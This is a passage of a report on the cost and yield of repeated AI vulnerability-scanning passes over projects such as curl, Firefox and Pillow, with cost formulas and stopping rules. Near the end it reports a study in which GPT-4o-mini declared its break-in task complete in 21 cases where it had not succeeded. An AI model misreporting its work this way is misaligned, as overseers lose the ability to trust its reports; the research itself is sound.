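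Reward and submission rules also affect what people choose to report. The curl project stopped paying for vulnerability reports early in 2026. GitHub now requires a working proof of concept, and Mozilla (2026) is adjusting its reward programme to focus on novel and high-impact research. Each of these changes could alter the number of reports, or the share that are duplicates, even if the code stays the same.

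A usable estimate would require each searcher's full list of findings, including those they decided not to send. The public record contains only the findings that remained after searchers, reviewers and maintainers had filtered them.

### Are heavily audited projects yielding less?

Figures published up to November 2026 show no clear decline for any heavily audited project. The best sign of one comes from curl, where Stenberg says in his October slides that new findings tend to be less serious. He also says the rate of reports isn't falling, though he expects it to eventually.

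The curl project received far fewer useful reports in 2025 than in 2026. Stenberg (2025) counted about two submissions a week, and by early July about 5% of that year's submissions had been genuine vulnerabilities, or roughly one every ten weeks. In 2026, Stenberg received hundreds of reports within a few months, all of them involving AI to some extent. By April, the share he could confirm had risen above its 2024 level, which predates the surge in AI reports.

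The claims that Anthropic's scanner emailed to curl in November also fit his observation about severity, since the scanner rated nearly all of them low. Lower severity could mean that searchers have already found most of the serious bugs, or that searching now takes so little effort that people report flaws they would once have ignored. In the second case, average severity would fall even if serious bugs kept turning up at the same rate.

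The Linux kernel is receiving more security reports, but many more people are now searching for bugs. Tarreau's figures from April imply 35 to 70 reports a week, more than ten times the rate two years earlier. Nobody has published how much searching produced these reports, so the yield per pass could be rising or falling.

There doesn't seem to be a published account of how many new vulnerabilities each successive audit of OpenSSL has found. AISLE's systems found some of OpenSSL's disclosed vulnerabilities, which HoF-Bench uses, so the code still contained flaws that earlier reviewers had missed. These findings don't show whether later audits are finding fewer new flaws.

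Firefox has the longest record. In the first audit, in February 2026, Anthropic found 22 security-sensitive bugs and 90 others with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Mozilla's announcement, *Firefox Hardening Security Vulnerabilities with Anthropic*. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 bugs were real. Mozilla then built its own harness, ran it at first with Opus 4.6, and reported dozens of additional vulnerabilities in its *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1* (2026). The 271 bugs from Mythos Preview followed in April. In May, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's latent bugs.

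The most recent detailed count is for Firefox 159, which Mozilla released on 27 October 2026. The release fixed 167 vulnerabilities, of which Mozilla rated 108 high, 52 moderate and seven low. According to *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, Mozilla's team reported 102 of them, OpenAI 41 and independent researchers 24.

Tamindir warns against comparing the 167 with counts from earlier releases, because Mozilla used to group memory errors found by its own team under shared entries and now publishes a separate entry for each bug. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) add in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

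Counting individual bugs still allows a rough comparison. Firefox 150 had three grouped entries containing 316 bugs in total, while Mozilla's team accounts for 102 of the fixes in Firefox 159. But releases were about four weeks apart until Mozilla sped them up in September, and Firefox 159 came only two weeks after the previous version. Adjusted to two weeks, the Firefox 150 count would be about 158. Mozilla's own yield may therefore have fallen since April, although April included a large backlog from a new model, and the amount of searching behind either release is unknown.

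The 41 vulnerabilities that OpenAI found suggest that a different searcher could still find many more. Mozilla rated all 41 high severity and credited 34 to Codex Security, OpenAI's agent for finding vulnerabilities, which had no credits in the previous release. None was a sandbox escape, a flaw that lets an attacker break out of the restricted process in which a browser runs a website's code. Mozilla's team, which had begun its work with Opus 4.6 by looking for that type of flaw, found 12 of the 13 sandbox escapes in this release. Some of the new findings could be in code that Mozilla had only recently added, and neither company has disclosed the scope of their collaboration.

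Anthropic's broader tests give a cleaner comparison of models. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview and two older models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. Each older model caused between 250 and 275 crashes in the two mildest of five severity classes, while Mythos caused 595, more than twice as many. These counts may include duplicates, because several entry points into one project can lead to the same bug.

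These results also don't show that a new model can add findings once an older model has stopped producing them, because each older model had only one run per entry point. More runs might have closed part of the gap. Testing this would require running the old model repeatedly until it found almost nothing, and only then switching. In the closest published test, on Pillow, other models added almost nothing after ten passes with gpt-5-mini, but that test drew only from a fixed list.

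In one part of Firefox, low yield does seem to mean the bugs are gone. Researchers had escaped the browser's sandbox several times through the same kind of weakness, so Mozilla changed the design to block the whole class. Mozilla later found in its logs that the model had made many attempts of this kind and that the new design had stopped them all. Few audit accounts include such logs, and without them readers can't tell whether a model found nothing because a defence worked or because it never tried that kind of attack.

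## When is another pass worth its cost?

Another pass is worth running if the real vulnerabilities it adds are worth more than the computing and the time spent checking its new reports. Let *G* be the expected number of new findings, *q* the share of them that prove real, and *w* the average value of a real one, which is higher for severe flaws. Let *C* be the computing cost of the pass and *k* the cost of checking one new finding. The pass pays for itself if

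$$G\,(qw-k)>C$$

The bracketed term is the net value of one new finding. If it is negative, the auditor loses money on every finding checked, so another pass is not worth running even if it is free.

### The tenth pass over Pillow

Wu and colleagues paid about $161 for each gpt-5-mini pass over Pillow, and the tenth pass added 5.5 new locations on average. That comes to $29 per new, unchecked finding. Nobody checked these locations, so the rest of the calculation needs assumptions. Suppose that each check costs $100, perhaps an hour of a specialist's time:

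| Share real (assumed) | Computing per real vulnerability | Checking per real vulnerability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $59 | $200 | about $260 |
| A tenth | $293 | $1,000 | about $1,290 |

Checking the findings makes up 77% of the total cost in both rows. If half the findings are real, halving the price of the model saves $29 per vulnerability, while halving the cost of a check saves $100.

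A share of one half is probably optimistic. In the scans of 14 other programs, only 30% of the findings that reached the runtime stage produced a signal there. At that rate, finding a real vulnerability in the tenth Pillow pass would cost about $430.

When checking is included, each real vulnerability costs $202 in the first pass and 28% more in the tenth, if half the findings are real. The tenth pass looks like much worse value on computing costs alone, because a finding from the first pass costs only $1.20. A falling yield therefore matters less than the accumulation curve suggests, as long as late findings are real as often as early ones.

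The formula also assumes that somebody has time to check the findings. Wu and colleagues still had 808 findings waiting for a runtime test, 704 of them from the operating system FreeBSD. When so many findings are untested, another pass mostly adds to the backlog.

### Expensive passes and cheap ones

The firmware study by MacDonald and colleagues shows that the price of a pass can matter little. Mjolnir passes with Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $180 each and averaged eight findings, and maintainers accepted all 24 findings from three passes. A single agent with the same model, which read the whole directory and had no review stage, cost $3.50 per pass and averaged 4.7 findings, of which maintainers accepted 11 of 14 in total. With the same assumed $100 per check, each real flaw costs about $123 with Mjolnir and $128 with the single agent, although a Mjolnir pass costs about 50 times as much. At $20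 per check, the single agent would be much cheaper, at about $26 per real flaw compared with $43.

Published costs per vulnerability usually exclude the cost of checking findings. Galea Curmi and Wilde report costs of $0.01 to $2.90 per confirmed security flaw on the Conduit gateway. These cover the search and the model's review of its own reports, but not merging, independent review or proofs of concept. The share of false or unresolved security findings ranged from 5.5% with DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 to 34.5% with Minimax-M3. If checking each finding costs $100, that difference adds $47 to the cost of each real flaw, far more than any difference in the cost of running the models.

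These published costs are also averages over both passes, and a second pass costs more per *new* flaw. GLM-5.3 cost $0.87 per confirmed flaw, or about $105 per pass. Averaged over the two possible orders of the passes, its second pass added 39 flaws, at $2.70 per new flaw.

Merging can be expensive too. In the PROBE benchmark of general bugs, it cost nearly seven times as much as the scanning.

### Are late findings less often real?

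There doesn't seem to be a published measurement of precision by the number of passes in which a finding appeared. The precision of a single pass is a poor substitute, because the share of real findings among the new ones can change a lot as passes accumulate. Take an invented program with 50 real flaws, each with a detection probability of 0.5, and 50 false claims, each with a probability of 0.1:

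| Pass | New real findings | New false findings | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 5 | 83% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 32% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 2% |

Swapping the two probabilities, so that the model repeats its mistakes in every pass and the real flaws are hard to spot, raises the share from 17% to 98%. Either could happen. All 25 passes over one small JavaScript project reported an injection that wasn't possible, and the firmware maintainers accepted at least 11 issues that had appeared in only one of three passes. Recurrence didn't settle the firmware reviewers' disagreements either, since half of the 26 disputed findings concerned two places in the code that came up in several runs.

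Tal and colleagues' study can't settle whether another pass is worth its cost, because a finding missing from the scanner's list may still be real. PROBE comes closer, because findings that recurred in all ten Luna passes matched a later fix more often than findings from an average pass did.

In another rough check, adding up the Conduit averages for all 24 configurations gives about 6,360 appearances of the 776 real findings in the 48 main runs, so each appeared in about eight runs on average. The false-report rates imply about 1,330 appearances of false or unresolved findings. The whole study recorded only 250 distinct findings of that kind, so each appeared in at least five runs on average. About 83% of the findings in an average run were therefore real, compared with at least 76% of those in the combined list.

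That suggests rare findings are somewhat less reliable but not mostly false. However, the 48 runs came from 24 different configurations, so a single model might not find the issues that are rare across these runs only in its later passes. Reviewers may also have merged false findings more loosely than real ones, which would make the combined list look too accurate.

### Are they less severe?

On Conduit, rare findings were clearly less severe. By the same calculation, the average critical or high flaw was found in about 20 runs, and the average medium or low flaw in about nine. An average run therefore found 42% of the 91 critical or high flaws and 18% of the other 174.

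Some of this gap may come from the severity labels, because a flaw that many models report has more chances to be rated high. Galea Curmi and Wilde also say that, according to feedback from maintainers, the models usually overstate severity. Cloudflare found that single runs find the simpler bugs, which is consistent with the pattern because a bug's simplicity doesn't determine its severity.

How much a drop in severity matters depends on how each severity level is weighted. Galea Curmi and Wilde count a critical flaw as 5, a high one as 4, a medium one as 3 and a low one as 2. On that scale, a pass that finds three low flaws scores higher than one that finds a single critical flaw. An auditor who considers a critical flaw worth a hundred low ones would stop much earlier on Conduit.

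### Reports the models had already rejected

Before paying for another pass, an auditor could recheck the reports discarded in earlier passes. Galea Curmi and Wilde did this for 24 runs by 12 models, which had dropped 1,350 reports. Of the 1,232 that the models had explicitly rejected, 680 turned out to be true.

Merging reduced the loss to 455 real findings, about 10% of all those the runs had made, counting each run separately. The models differed widely:

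| Model | Reports dropped | Later judged true | Share of real findings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 6 | 98% |
| Grok 4.6 | 9 | 9 | 97% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 254 | 189 | 91% |
| GLM-5.3 | 184 | 108 | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 100 | 66 | 77% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 had the lowest rate of false security findings in the study, but it also lost a larger share of its real findings than any of the other 11 audited models. Its strict self-check may explain both results.

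These results favour merging before filtering. A harness that filters first judges each report alone, so it may discard one wording of a flaw while keeping another. Merging first lets it attach a rejected report to the finding it repeats, and only groups with no surviving report need a second look. It also shows where another pass has merely reversed a verdict. For example, if pass 1 reports a flaw and then rejects it, and pass 2 reports it and keeps it, a table built after filtering makes the flaw look like a new discovery by pass 2.

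Checking all 1,232 rejections at $100 each would cost about $270 per recovered finding. A second GLM-5.3 pass would cost less, at about $120 per new security flaw, if its new findings are as accurate as its others. Checking rejections also becomes less worthwhile as an audit grows, because other runs had already found nearly everything the models rejected. Only 27 of the recovered findings were new to the whole study, so 1,350 checks would cost $5,000 per new finding. Checking rejected reports is therefore most worthwhile after one or two passes.

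### Four stopping rules

Applied to the ten Pillow passes, four common kinds of rule give very different answers:

| Rule | Result on Pillow |
|---|---|
| Stop after five passes | Stops with 208 of the 243 locations, on average |
| Stop when a pass adds nothing new | Never stops within ten passes |
| Stop when Q1/*m* falls below 1 | Keeps going, because Q1/*m* is still 5.5 |
| Stop at an 80% chance of finding half the known vulnerabilities | Can never succeed, because only five of the 21 reached the model |

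A fixed number of passes is easy to budget for, but it doesn't account for what the passes find. The Pillow curve was fairly flat after five passes, while the fifth firmware pass still added 13% of the total.

Stopping after a pass that reports nothing new is a rule sensitive to noise. Each of the ten Pillow passes reported at least one location that no other pass did, so every pass would have added something in any order. The rule can also end an audit far too early. In the JavaScript study, Claude Opus 4.6 Medium had no one-off findings but missed about a third of the scanner's list.

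Q1/*m*, the average gain from the last pass, uses all the passes and so depends less on luck. It can also be compared directly with the break-even limit, since another pass pays for itself only while the expected gain is above *C*/(*qw* − *k*). If a real vulnerability is worth $2,000, the limit for Pillow is 0.18 new findings per pass when half are real and 1.6 when a tenth are. The observed 5.5 is well above both limits, but their ninefold difference shows that the rule depends heavily on the unknown share of findings that are real.

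Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas propose a similar rule for beta testing, in which testing continues until the share of reports describing a defect reported only once falls below a tolerated risk. On Pillow that share is 55 of 1,343, or 4.1%, so a 5% limit would end the audit even though the next pass should add five or six locations. They also point out that each estimate applies only to the moment the developer computes it. An auditor who recomputes it after every pass and stops at the first low value will tend to stop at one that is low by chance.

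A target for known bugs works differently. Suppose an auditor has 20 known flaws, each with a detection probability of 0.3, and wants at least an 80% chance of finding 18 of them. Seven passes give about 77% and eight give about 89%, so the auditor needs eight. If three of the 20 never reach the model, no number of passes is enough. This is the only one of the four rules that can reveal a blind spot, and it is a good reason to test a setup on old vulnerabilities before repeating it many times. (*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection* used a target of this kind to compare scanning costs.)

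### What a run of quiet passes shows

Suppose the last *n* passes found nothing new. Let *r* be the chance that one more pass finds something. During a quiet spell the list of findings doesn't change, so if the passes are independent and alike, *r* stays the same throughout. The chance of *n* quiet passes in a row is then (1 − *r*)^*n*. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for *r*:

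$$(1-r)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. If *r* were above the limit, a quiet spell of that length would happen less than 5% of the time. The approximation is slightly too cautious for short spells:

| Quiet passes (*n*) | Exact upper limit on *r* | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
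| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |

After three quiet passes, the chance that the next one finds something could still be above 50%. To bring the limit below 10%, the auditor needs 29 quiet passes, which would cost about $4,700 at Pillow prices. The rule still holds when verdicts within a pass are correlated, as in the Pillow batches, because it treats each whole pass as one trial.

A pass can report few or no new findings even when flaws remain. If it reads the notes from earlier passes, it can repeat their wrong "safe" verdicts. The merging step can also hide new flaws by absorbing them into old findings. Cloudflare warns that an API error sometimes arrives as ordinary text in a response marked as successful, so the harness can log a failed run as a clean one.

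An upper limit on the chance of a new finding, calculated from a run of passes that found nothing new, will be too low if the auditor waits for such a run to appear. Suppose each pass has a 45% chance of finding something new. Five passes chosen in advance will all find nothing new about 5% of the time, but the chance of five such passes in a row somewhere in the first 20 is 36%. An auditor should therefore decide in advance which passes to count, for example by choosing after pass 10 to run exactly five more.

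Like the other estimates, even a valid limit leaves out flaws that the setup can't detect.

### Rules in published harnesses

Cloudflare repeats its Gapfill passes until they stop producing findings, with a strict cap on tasks per repository to limit spending if the findings continue. It also budgets by repository, so that money goes to the ones still yielding bugs, and reruns tasks that returned no findings, which offers some protection against broken runs.

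GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* recommends several runs on the same code, because a second run can give entirely different results, and suggests using another model for the second run. Each run takes an hour or two on a medium-sized repository, and people verify the results by hand. The guide gives no threshold for deciding when another run is worthwhile.

Some harnesses let the model decide when a single pass is over. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) prompts the model to stop only when it is certain that no distinct vulnerabilities remain within reach. But a model's certainty is weak evidence that none remain. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini made 100 attempts to break into three services. It ended 28 of them before the step limit by declaring the work complete, but in 21 of those it had not broken into all three.

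*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) found that two models made further progress on exploitation tasks when prompted to continue after they first stopped. The models later tried to stop several times in quick succession, and after that they rarely made more progress in the same session. If the same is true of audits, it makes sense to prompt an agent to continue once or twice and then start a fresh pass.

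### When to start again

Saturation applies to one version of the code and one setup, so a change to either requires a new table of findings and a new count of passes that found nothing new. The old findings remain useful, but their detection probabilities may have changed.

Changed code often doesn't need a full audit. Three projects run Mjolnir on the files edited in each proposed change, and it scanned more than 800 changes in four months. It compares new reports with open findings from earlier runs to avoid repeating those findings. But a change can also make an unedited file unsafe, for example by removing a check that the file relied on. Cloudflare runs its large scans periodically, and the longest took just over 14 hours. It recommends smaller harnesses for individual changes.

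Fixing a bug can also expose others. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a defect to a closed door, because testers can't reach the code behind it until someone fixes the defect. A model that reads source code can examine that code before the fix, but a harness that needs a working test may not be able to confirm what the model finds.

One trial pass is a sensible way to start with a new model. The auditor can compare the number of new findings from that pass with Q1/*m*, which is roughly what another pass of the old setup would add. On Pillow, an eleventh gpt-5-mini pass should add about 5.5 locations for $161, or about $29 each. A GPT-5.6 Luna pass cost $71 and could add at most four locations to those found in the ten earlier passes, so each new location might have cost as little as $18.

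A provider can also change a model without renaming it. Cloudflare notes that sampling settings, caching and the effort a model puts into each answer can all change within one version. An auditor who regularly tests the model on a few known flaws has some chance of noticing such changes.
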